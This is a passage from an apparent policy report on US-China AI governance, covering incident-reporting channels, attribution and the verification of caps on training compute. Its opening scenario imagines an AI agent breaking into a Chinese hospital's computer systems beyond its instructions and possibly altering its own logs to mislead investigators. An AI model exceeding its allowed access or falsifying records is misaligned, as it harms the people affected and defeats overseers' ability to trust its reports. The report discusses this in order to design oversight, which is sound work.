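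The two governments would also need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another US think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the agent only read the Guangzhou hospital's appointment system, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would produce more messages, many of them trivial. Under Chan's, Beijing might find the agent before Washington had explained it, which risks the misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson adds that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

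Bessent and He Lifeng can agree on a channel, but a finance minister and a vice-premier can't be expected to answer it at all hours and interpret server logs. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. CAISI and CnAISDA are the obvious candidates, but both may lack the authority to order a company to stop an agent, so the staff would probably need a direct line to whoever has it.

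The last requirement is a way to protect sensitive information, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on it. A useful first message could be short, giving the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent used, the company's instructions to it, and whether the company had stopped it. The hospital would also want to know how the agent got in. If the agent used a previously unknown software flaw, explaining it would help the hospital close the hole but would also give Chinese intelligence a new way into American systems that run the same software. Washington could wait for the software maker to issue a fix, but the hospital would remain exposed in the meantime. Beijing would face a similar choice, because confirming which intrusions it had seen would show Washington what Chinese defences can detect.

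### Attribution and assurance across two stacks

The hospital's engineers trace the intrusion to a server in an American cloud. The server's address shows who owns it, but not who rented it or whether the user was a company, a criminal or a spy. The cloud provider knows who the customer was, and the AI company has the agent's logs, but Chinese police cannot order either to hand over records.

If the company had rented the server from Alibaba Cloud, Chinese investigators could have started with records in China. Such arrangements will become rarer as American developers use American clouds and Chinese developers use Chinese ones. An agent could also route its traffic through a hacked machine in Malaysia, which would involve a third government and a third set of records.

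Besides establishing who was responsible, Washington has to convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The American company could share the part of its logs that covers the hospital. If they list a connection at 02:14:07 and the hospital's own logs show the same connection, Beijing has good evidence that the company's agent was responsible. The match would not show whether the intrusion was deliberate, because an intelligence agency could have directed the agent and produced the same logs. The company might also unknowingly send false records if the agent had altered them.

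Repeating the incident in a laboratory would be more persuasive. Chinese engineers could give the same model the same instructions and see whether it tries to break out. With a closed American model, they could do this only if its developer gave them access.

The case is different if the agent runs on a Chinese open model such as Kimi K3 and breaks into a hospital's computer systems in Ohio. American engineers can download K3 and try to reproduce what the agent did. But anyone in the world could have been running it, and Moonshot, K3's developer, has no customer records for copies on other people's computers. The Chinese government might truthfully reply that it did not know who was responsible. Open models therefore make it easier than closed ones for outsiders to work out why an agent acted as it did, but harder to find who was running it.

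Most of this difficulty would exist even if both countries shared every cloud and model, because companies would still keep their logs private and governments would still suspect each other of lying. Separate stacks make it more likely that one government controls all the records of an incident. A channel for reporting accidents could also give governments a reason to lie. Once they expect accidents to be reported, silence after an intrusion looks like an admission that it was deliberate, and a government caught spying could claim that an agent had escaped.

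### The leaders' positions on wider rules

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". On the same day, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. In July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

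The two positions leave some room for a bilateral arrangement. According to the Chinese ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", and at APEC he objected to global regulation rather than to talks with Beijing. Xi supports common rules but may not accept limits on how fast China develops AI. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above everything and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

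Each government also prefers to keep its own controls. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export restrictions, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Yet Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

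Both countries belong to the United Nations, APEC and the G20. China hosted APEC in 2026 and the United States is hosting the G20, and in May Trump and Xi promised to support each other's summits. So far, bringing the leaders together has mattered more than the forums' own work on AI. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a separate declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but contained no new arms-control agreement. If that dialogue goes ahead, the three governments could use it to define what human control of nuclear weapons means.

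## Could an agreement be verified when neither side trusts the other's chips?

Washington and Beijing have so far made no promises that limit computing. If they agreed to cap training runs, each would need to check the other's data centres without relying on the chips' own reports. In principle, they could do this by measuring chips from outside, repeating a sample of the chips' work or questioning the people who run them. But the methods that could start soon would put foreign inspectors inside data centres, and most of the less intrusive ones need years of development.

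### What an inspector must establish

Suppose the rule is that nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed caps. A Chinese company declares a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, and says it spent the past month answering chatbot users and training small models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly by researchers at RAND, divide the inspector's job into four questions:

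- Did the declared jobs run as the company describes?
- Did those jobs obey the rule?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there large clusters that nobody has declared?

A company that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so an agreement is only about as strong as that check.

The checks also have to be precise. At 40 per cent efficiency, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, so a run that broke a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could use just 1 per cent of the month's computing. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so enforcing the cap would take more precision than the methods are meant to provide.

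### Which methods work on any chip

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: security features in the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle be used to answer all four questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on inspections and on limiting the connections between chips. The table combines the two lists.

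| Method | What it does | Needs the chip designer's help? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Chip signs records of what it ran | Yes | Partly built, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices sample data passing between servers or chips | Yes between chips, less so between servers | Needs development |
| Physical sensors, with rerunning | Inspectors test whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Useful but not essential | Needs development |
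| Connection limits | Groups of chips stay too isolated to train together | Probably not | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| On-site inspections and cameras | Inspectors count chips and confirm they stay put | No | Could start at once |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches | No | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | No | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for breaches and hidden sites | No | Already in use |

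Security features built into a chip would give inspectors the clearest view of what it computes. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of the code and data behind each model. Huawei, like Nvidia, has built or announced some of the necessary features. But Washington would have to trust Huawei's keys and firmware, and the same problem limits timed location checks. Existing features are also vulnerable to attack. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. If inspectors rejected the features in today's chips, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

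Network taps avoid relying on the chip, but they could keep only a sample of the traffic. A link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Analysts would then have to work out from fragments which program had run, a problem nobody has fully solved. They would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. Tapping the faster links between individual chips would mean redesigning proprietary hardware such as Nvidia's NVLink.

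Sensors, such as an electricity meter on each server, are simpler. The meter shows when the server's chips are working, and inspectors can compare those hours with the declared jobs. In thirty days, the 100,000 chips in the example provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared jobs would take 69 million if the company ran them efficiently. The other 3 million are enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four forbidden runs. An honest company with slightly inefficient software would show the same gap, so inspectors would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

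Software can also classify a computing job from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in clouds whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside, which would hinder training across groups while still letting each group run models. Suppose the outside link carries 10 megabytes a second. A group writing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would use less than half a megabyte a second. But groups training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 together would have to exchange updates for 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one full set would take about 37 hours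 to send, and a training run needs many thousands of sets. A single group of 128 H100s working alone would need seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit works on both Ascend and Nvidia chips, and inspectors never have to see the company's code. Its main weakness is that researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication.

Verification methods that rely on people don't depend on the chips. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper 1,254, and any member of a team that large might report a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. To avoid exposure, a government could give forbidden work to a small, closely watched team. Such teams will become easier to assemble as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

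### Rerunning a sample of the work

A company that used some chips for a forbidden run would have to invent other work to account for the chips' time. Inspectors can look for invented work by rerunning some of what the company reported.

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model's parameters, called a checkpoint. The developer would log the data and code used between each checkpoint and the next, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the whole log so that it could not change the log later without being detected. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training from the earlier checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the later one.

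If 1 per cent of the segments are false, each random pick has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a true one. With 300 picks, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

In the example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes up 1 per cent of the month's computing, so a sample of 300 segments suits that site. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would take up 10 per cent of the month's computing, and a sample of 30 would have about the same chance of catching it. If only 0.1 per cent of segments were false, a sample of 300 would catch one 26 per cent of the time.

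Rerunning a sample of the training takes fairly little compute. If DeepSeek-V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours of training were logged in 10,000 equal segments, rerunning 300 of them would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 3 per cent of the original compute. A cluster of 512 similar chips could finish in under a week.

The 95 per cent figure assumes, above all, that the company has declared every chip. Undeclared chips produce no log, so rerunning cannot detect what they do, and inspectors have to find them by other means.

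It also assumes that a false segment fails the test. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to evade the test. A developer could splice together records from two real runs, leaving only one false segment, at the join. In a log of 10,000 segments, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors would therefore need a check that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. A developer could also hide finished parameters in the "training data" and submit code that copies them into the model. That segment would reproduce perfectly even though no training took place. Inspectors could counter this by checking that the code has the normal structure of training and by requiring a random starting point and data order. Experiments support some of these defences, but testing has been limited, and someone may find a new attack.

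### Reproducing Huawei results on Nvidia chips

Checking a computation by rerunning it also depends on the same work giving the same result twice, which is difficult even on one kind of chip. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result of 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, the result of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but perform trillions of additions, and different chips may perform them in different orders.

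Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove these differences when running a finished model, for instance by using whole-number arithmetic and recording every random choice. Training is harder because small differences carry over from one step to the next. In some training experiments, the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating, but this still needs testing for runs that move between Ascend and Nvidia chips. The two may not support the same number formats, as Huawei's engineers found with DeepSeek-V3 on the Ascend 910C. Inspectors could accept a looser match, but that would make cheating harder to detect.

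American inspectors could instead rerun Chinese work on Ascend chips that they control, but Huawei might have built the chips to detect a test and return the expected result. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the code to run on trusted hardware and checking that the results roughly agree. Simulating an Ascend chip in software on trusted machines would be more exact, but one of their interviewees estimated that it would take around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, simulating one of the 10,000 segments in the V3 example would take about as much computing as V3's whole training run.

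The rerun would need a secure location, because the company has to hand over its model and data. One option is a jointly guarded cluster. Inspectors supply the chips and control the machines, while the host country guards the outer room and lets out only a small amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". If American inspectors brought Nvidia chips to such a cluster in China, the US government would presumably have to license their export.

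### How two rivals could trust one device

Meters and network taps raise the same trust problem as chips, on a smaller scale. American inspectors would fear that a Chinese-made meter gave false readings, and the Chinese host would fear that an American-made one could be used to spy. Baker and colleagues outline how the two sides might come to trust the same device.

Suppose the two countries need 1,000 power meters. They first agree on one published design, kept as simple as possible, which engineers from both countries examine for flaws. Both sides watch the factory make the meters, perhaps in a third country. Each side then picks some of the finished meters at random for an inspection that destroys them. Technicians strip the chips inside layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. The remaining meters go into data centres in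 cases that show signs of tampering, and inspectors return to check a random sample of the cases.

The arithmetic is the same as for rerunning. If 5 per cent of the meters are false, destroying 60 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one meter in 1,000 is false, the chance is 6 per cent. This protects the inspectors better than the host, because concealing a large training run would take many false meters but a spy might need only one. The host would therefore need other protection as well, such as keeping the meters off the internet and letting inspectors read them only on site and under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, does with its own equipment.

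Inspectors could check a meter much more easily than an AI chip. A modern processor can have up to 100 layers, and its designer would have to reveal valuable secrets for inspectors to check it. The number of meters could still be a problem, because fairly precise accounting might need one for every AI chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

### What a second supply chain adds

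Inspectors would also have to watch Huawei's supply chain, which includes SMIC's factories, Chinese packaging plants and the memory makers CXMT and XMC. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that authorities cannot track. At SMIC, only Beijing could do this unless other countries used coercion.

Inspectors at SMIC would have to count working chips as well as wafers. If SMIC gives Huawei 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, and inspectors believe that 50 per cent of the dies work when 51 per cent do, they miss about 84,000 chips a year. Those chips equal 42,000 H100s, enough for four sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Inspectors could catch much of this error by also counting memory, since each finished chip needs memory as well as a working die, but they would then have to inspect another set of factories.

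Each chip design also needs its own checks. To trust a chip's security features, inspectors would have to examine its design, compare samples with that design and review every firmware update. They would have to repeat this for each of Huawei's Ascend designs and for chips from Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. A power meter works on all of them, but inspectors still have to know how fast each chip is. If a chip were 25 per cent faster than its designer claimed, the owner could use a fifth of its capacity for undeclared work. Tests against known chips should reveal a difference that large. Chinese inspectors would need the same tests for Nvidia's chips.

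One advantage of a second supply chain is that a hidden flaw in one company's chips is unlikely to appear in the same form in a rival's. Inspectors could therefore run the same calculation on Nvidia and Huawei hardware and investigate any disagreement. This works only if chips without such flaws produce results that match closely enough for a flaw to stand out.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

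The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Scher also works, has produced the most detailed plan for using these methods between the two countries. Its researchers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction if companies build it too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades.

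The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each country could also check the other's compliance independently.

To enforce these limits, the draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In Chinese hardware, the limit is about 31 Ascend 950DTs or 20 Ascend 910Cs, so all of Huawei's 384-chip super-nodes would have to be in monitored facilities. Governments would find existing chips through company declarations, sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, then move them into these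 facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

The limit is low so that a small cluster that escaped notice could not break the main rule quickly. At 40 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a cluster of that size draws only about 24 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to pick out, and an owner could divide thousands of chips among many small sites. The draft therefore depends heavily on sales records and human sources.

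The limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²² after three years, which 16 H100s could perform in about ten weeks. This is their main reason for proposing restrictions on research as well as chips.

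The treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt investors and risk leaking secrets, and that neither government currently wants it. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how great they think the danger is. A reader who thinks extinction very unlikely would probably find the plan far out of proportion, while someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, as many of the experts they cite do, might not. The cap is also strict by today's standards. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took about 4–5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a developer could not train either from scratch under the treaty.

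### Checking what researchers work on

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because it can take very little computing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computing in under four days. Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters reliably. But researchers can confirm some of the most valuable ideas only in larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

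Scher therefore looks mostly at people and organisations, and lists 28 possible measures. Which ones would help depends on who is breaking the rules.

A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could have inspectors permanently on site, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. AI systems could read the company's code and report to the inspectors only whether they had found forbidden work. The inspectors would have to make sure that the AI systems saw all the code and had not been tricked.

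A secret state project would be much harder to find, since it might use a small team in an undeclared data centre. Scher suggests international search warrants, modelled on the short-notice inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. Countries have no right to refuse those inspections, but none has ever requested one, so they are weak evidence that a government would let inspectors into a secret laboratory. Rewards might encourage whistleblowers to come forward. A US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

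Independent researchers would be the hardest to watch, but Scher expects them to progress slowly unless they discover a new approach. Criminalising the research would also deter investors and most law-abiding scientists. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

Most of these measures do not depend on whose chips the researchers use. An exception is the suggestion to monitor chip design through Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three main suppliers of design software. If Chinese designers switched to Chinese software, inspectors would also need access to the Chinese suppliers.

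### Readiness, cost and secrecy

Governments could begin with inspections, cameras and interviews if they allowed the access. Most of the technical methods are not ready, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, two that Ansari thinks a treaty would need most. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the guard processor, which checks an AI chip's work from outside the chip. They think engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, though it would raise the same questions of trust as a meter.

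Research on such processors has received little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for related work in 2025. They want rival experts to attack working prototypes before any government relies on them. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, so a device need not be tamper-proof. That standard is easier to meet and resembles the IAEA's, but it works only if inspectors can return to examine the devices.

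Secrecy may be a greater obstacle than cost. Inspectors who could copy a company's parameters would have the whole model, so Baker and colleagues want tests to run inside sealed systems that report only a few bits of information. To rerun a chatbot's work, a company would also have to store what users typed. Storage would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model, but the text might include medical records or government documents. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the text for only a few days or storing only a random sample.

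Governments would also have to reveal where their computing is. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases, even though those were obvious targets. But Beijing would have to give up the secrecy that surrounded the 2025 computing survey. Military data centres pose a harder choice, because a government could move a forbidden run there if an agreement exempted them, but inspecting them would require giving foreigners access to some of the most secret computers in either country.

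A lower chip threshold would require inspectors to watch more people. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to very large clusters, partly to restrain government power, and suggest that a threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would cover many universities and small companies. Its researchers admit that governments could abuse this monitoring, but argue that a private company controlling superintelligence would concentrate power more dangerously. That argument may persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but a government could misuse a register of chips and researchers even if superintelligence never arrived.

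## Would an agreement between two blocs be easier or harder to reach and keep?

Even if inspectors could verify a limit on training, both governments would have to want to sign it and later prefer keeping it to cheating. Separate stacks might make signing slightly easier, because neither country would be running its AI on chips its rival could disable. But they would probably make the agreement harder to keep, because each country would know less about the other and Washington would lose a way to punish violations.

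### Why two blocs might make it easier

The most common argument that an agreement would be easier is that only two governments have to agree. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites older research that found rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. Scher and colleagues would start their proposed treaty's executive council with only the US and China, because rules are easier to change when fewer members must consent.

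The US and China already led in AI when nearly everyone trained on Nvidia hardware, so this argument does not depend on separate chips. The split does add government control over production, since Beijing could order SMIC to stop making Ascend chips without asking anyone in Taiwan or South Korea.

Each government may also be able to bind its own companies. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American officials were using export controls to decide which US models companies could release, and to whom. China was moving towards making its most capable models closed. Two governments with such powers could agree on a release rule and apply it at home. But an American promise may not outlast the president who makes it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this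 has made it harder for Trump to deliver what he promised.

Separate stacks could also make an agreement easier to reach because neither side would need to fear that the other could switch off its chips. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print, though it follows from the H20 dispute. Suppose a treaty required every large cluster to stop when an authority declined to renew its licence. If Chinese clusters ran on Nvidia chips and Nvidia held the keys, the treaty would give Washington power over much of China's economy. If they ran on Ascend chips, Beijing would hold the keys and could accept the licence requirement more easily, but the requirement would reassure the Americans much less.

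### Why they might make it harder

A country that depends on its rival's chips has something to lose if it cheats on an agreement, and it would lose more the longer it took to replace those chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues more generally that the power of a supply chokepoint depends on stockpiles, switching costs and the time needed to build new capacity, as well as on market share.

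Washington has already imposed much of this penalty. Nvidia no longer expects any revenue from China, so a threat to halt its sales would now achieve little. Rented computing abroad still gives Washington leverage, but that leverage will also shrink if BIS refuses most licences.

Having less information also makes each side more suspicious. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that countries may assume their rivals are secretly cheating and start cheating too, to avoid falling behind. If American inspectors cannot see SMIC's production records, they may mistake an accounting error for evidence of a hidden cluster.

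Third countries could also turn to the other supplier. Opponents of the Chip Security Act expect tracking to drive buyers away, and a treaty's inspection rules might do the same, though nobody seems to have worked through this argument for a treaty.

### A simple model of cheating

Suppose a country gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects and loses *L* if the other side catches it, which happens with probability *d*. On average, cheating is worth

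(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*.

This is negative, and the country complies, when *d* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 10, the other side needs more than a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. If *L* falls to 2, it needs more than an 83 per cent chance.

Suppose China would gain 4 by breaking a training limit. It still buys many American chips and would lose them if caught, so the loss, *L*, is 10. If inspectors have a 60 per cent chance of catching it, cheating is worth 4 − (0.6 × 10) = −2, and China complies. After a full split, the United States can impose a loss of only 2, so cheating is worth 4 − (0.6 × 2) = 2.8 even with the same inspectors. If the split also raises the gain from cheating to 6 and reduces the chance of detection to 40 per cent, cheating is worth 6 − (0.4 × 2) = 5.2, and the loss would have to exceed 15 to deter it.

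The split changes American incentives less than Chinese ones, because the United States never depended on Chinese AI chips and so has no supply to lose. However, Chinese inspectors might find it harder to understand what unfamiliar Nvidia hardware was doing.

Repeated inspections can make up for some of the lost penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar rule for companies that might break data-protection law. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80 per cent of the faults in those 8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one year and 69 per cent over three. If the 20 controls were data centres, three annual rounds would meet the 50 per cent threshold but not the 83 per cent one. A forbidden training run might also finish within two months, before the second round.

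### What the model leaves out

The model treats cheating as a single decision by a country that does not worry about its rival's behaviour or the danger of the technology. The next table adds one complication at a time. The added amounts are invented, as *G* and *L* were.

| Situation | Detection needed if *L* = 10 | Detection needed if *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 50% | 83% |
| A cheat who is caught also loses future cooperation worth 10 | 33% | 45% |
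| Complying has an expected cost of 4, because the rival may be cheating | 70% | No rate is high enough |
| Cheating exposes the cheat itself to danger, at an expected cost of 4 | 30% | 50% |

If the blocs no longer trade chips, the threat of ending future cooperation can replace the threat of cutting off chip sales as a penalty for breaking an agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that no outside authority enforces arms control, so countries mostly rely on reciprocity, where one side stops complying if the other does.

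Fear of falling behind makes a country more likely to cheat. In the table's worst case, a country would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose 2 by cheating and expects to lose 4 by complying. Better information about the rival would help more in that case than a larger penalty.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, because a country that restarts the race also loses that protection. The agreement is less stable the more a head start improves the chance of winning for whichever country cheats first. A government that dismisses the danger would weigh only the head start when deciding whether to cheat.

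Gan models how a pause changes over time. A leader and a follower six months behind both pause, and if one is caught cheating, the other resumes the race. In his main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but detection has to come before the follower catches up. A secret programme that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts.

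A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's assumed cost no agreement could begin. So a pause would become harder to keep if Huawei's production approached Nvidia's. Huawei is a long way from that, producing less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia.

In the model, most of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving that flow, for instance by preventing distillation, would give the leader almost three more months to respond. But if the follower replaced the borrowed ideas with enough research of its own to keep pace, the leader would have less time than before.

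Gan's payoffs are invented and his dates are not forecasts. He also leaves out what countries reveal by admitting inspectors. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

China's stack still depends on foreign tools, which gives the United States and its allies a different form of leverage. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits. China has no equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. McGuire thinks equipment controls have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip released in 2020.

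Congress is close to tightening these controls through the MATCH Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban sales of these lithography machines anywhere in China and put strict limits on five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. Beijing denounced the bill and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

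The bill's restrictions on maintenance could have the fastest effect. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year without these engineers, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many parts. Replacement lasers might be harder to obtain, but a Beijing company could eventually supply them.

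Even if a maintenance ban worked, it would take effect slowly. China's existing chips would keep working, and a two-month training run could be over before the first factory machine failed. The ban would better deter a violation that required years' worth of new chips.

If the ban is written into law, a president also could not lift it in exchange for a Chinese concession without going back to Congress, and could not use the threat of imposing it because it would already be in force. Eastland reports that the final bill softens the maintenance ban, so that companies would need American permission instead. If the law leaves officials free to grant that permission, this might preserve some leverage, because they could grant it while China kept to an agreement and stop after a violation.

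China can also apply economic pressure. It restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 and could reimpose those controls or its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says new rare-earth controls would end the two countries' trade truce. Because such measures hurt entire industries, either government might hesitate to use them over a disputed power-meter reading.

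### Do export controls bring China to the table?

Some people think American pressure is the way to get a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place, so Washington should threaten throttling, presumably by restricting China's computing, to encourage a mutual slowdown. Anthropic argues that democracies can shape the rules for AI if they lead in developing it, and credits export controls with defending their lead in computing. There is some sign that pressure gets Beijing's attention. Days after the November rule on rented computing, Xi met Trump at the airport, a rare gesture, and the economist Alicia García Herrero told the Straits Times that China "needs to stop this spiral" of controls.

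Others think the same pressure makes every safety proposal look like a trap. Jake Sullivan has said that China sees American limits this way. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated social media account, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology. The article recommends keeping AI safety separate from the rest of the economic contest. That would be difficult when the proposed limits and the export controls concern the same chips.

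The record of the talks better supports the second view. The dispute over controls dominated the 2024 session, and talks resumed two years later mainly because of alarm over Mythos. But the controls have not stopped the two sides from talking. Beijing seems to want relief from the controls most, and there is no public sign that Washington has offered it in exchange for limits on AI. Until Washington does, nobody can know whether China would accept.

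American officials also fear being trapped. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials in Washington regret earlier bargains, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and won concessions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US policy as split between making deals over technology and enforcing controls strictly, and calls a middle path most likely. If so, Beijing might have little reason to believe American threats or offers.

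### How far the Soviet comparison goes

The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms control agreements without sharing a supply chain. Neither could punish a violation by cutting off the other's supplies, but each could respond by building more missiles. Separate technology therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, provided each side can detect cheating in time to respond.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks the comparison with missile agreements fails. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China in September (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He is right that AI is harder to observe. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first missile limits, agreed in 1972, by photographing launch sites with their own satellites, but satellites cannot show what a data centre is training. His conclusion is too strong,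 though, because on-site inspection of missiles began only in the late 1980s, after years of less intrusive agreements. AI verification could develop in a similar way.

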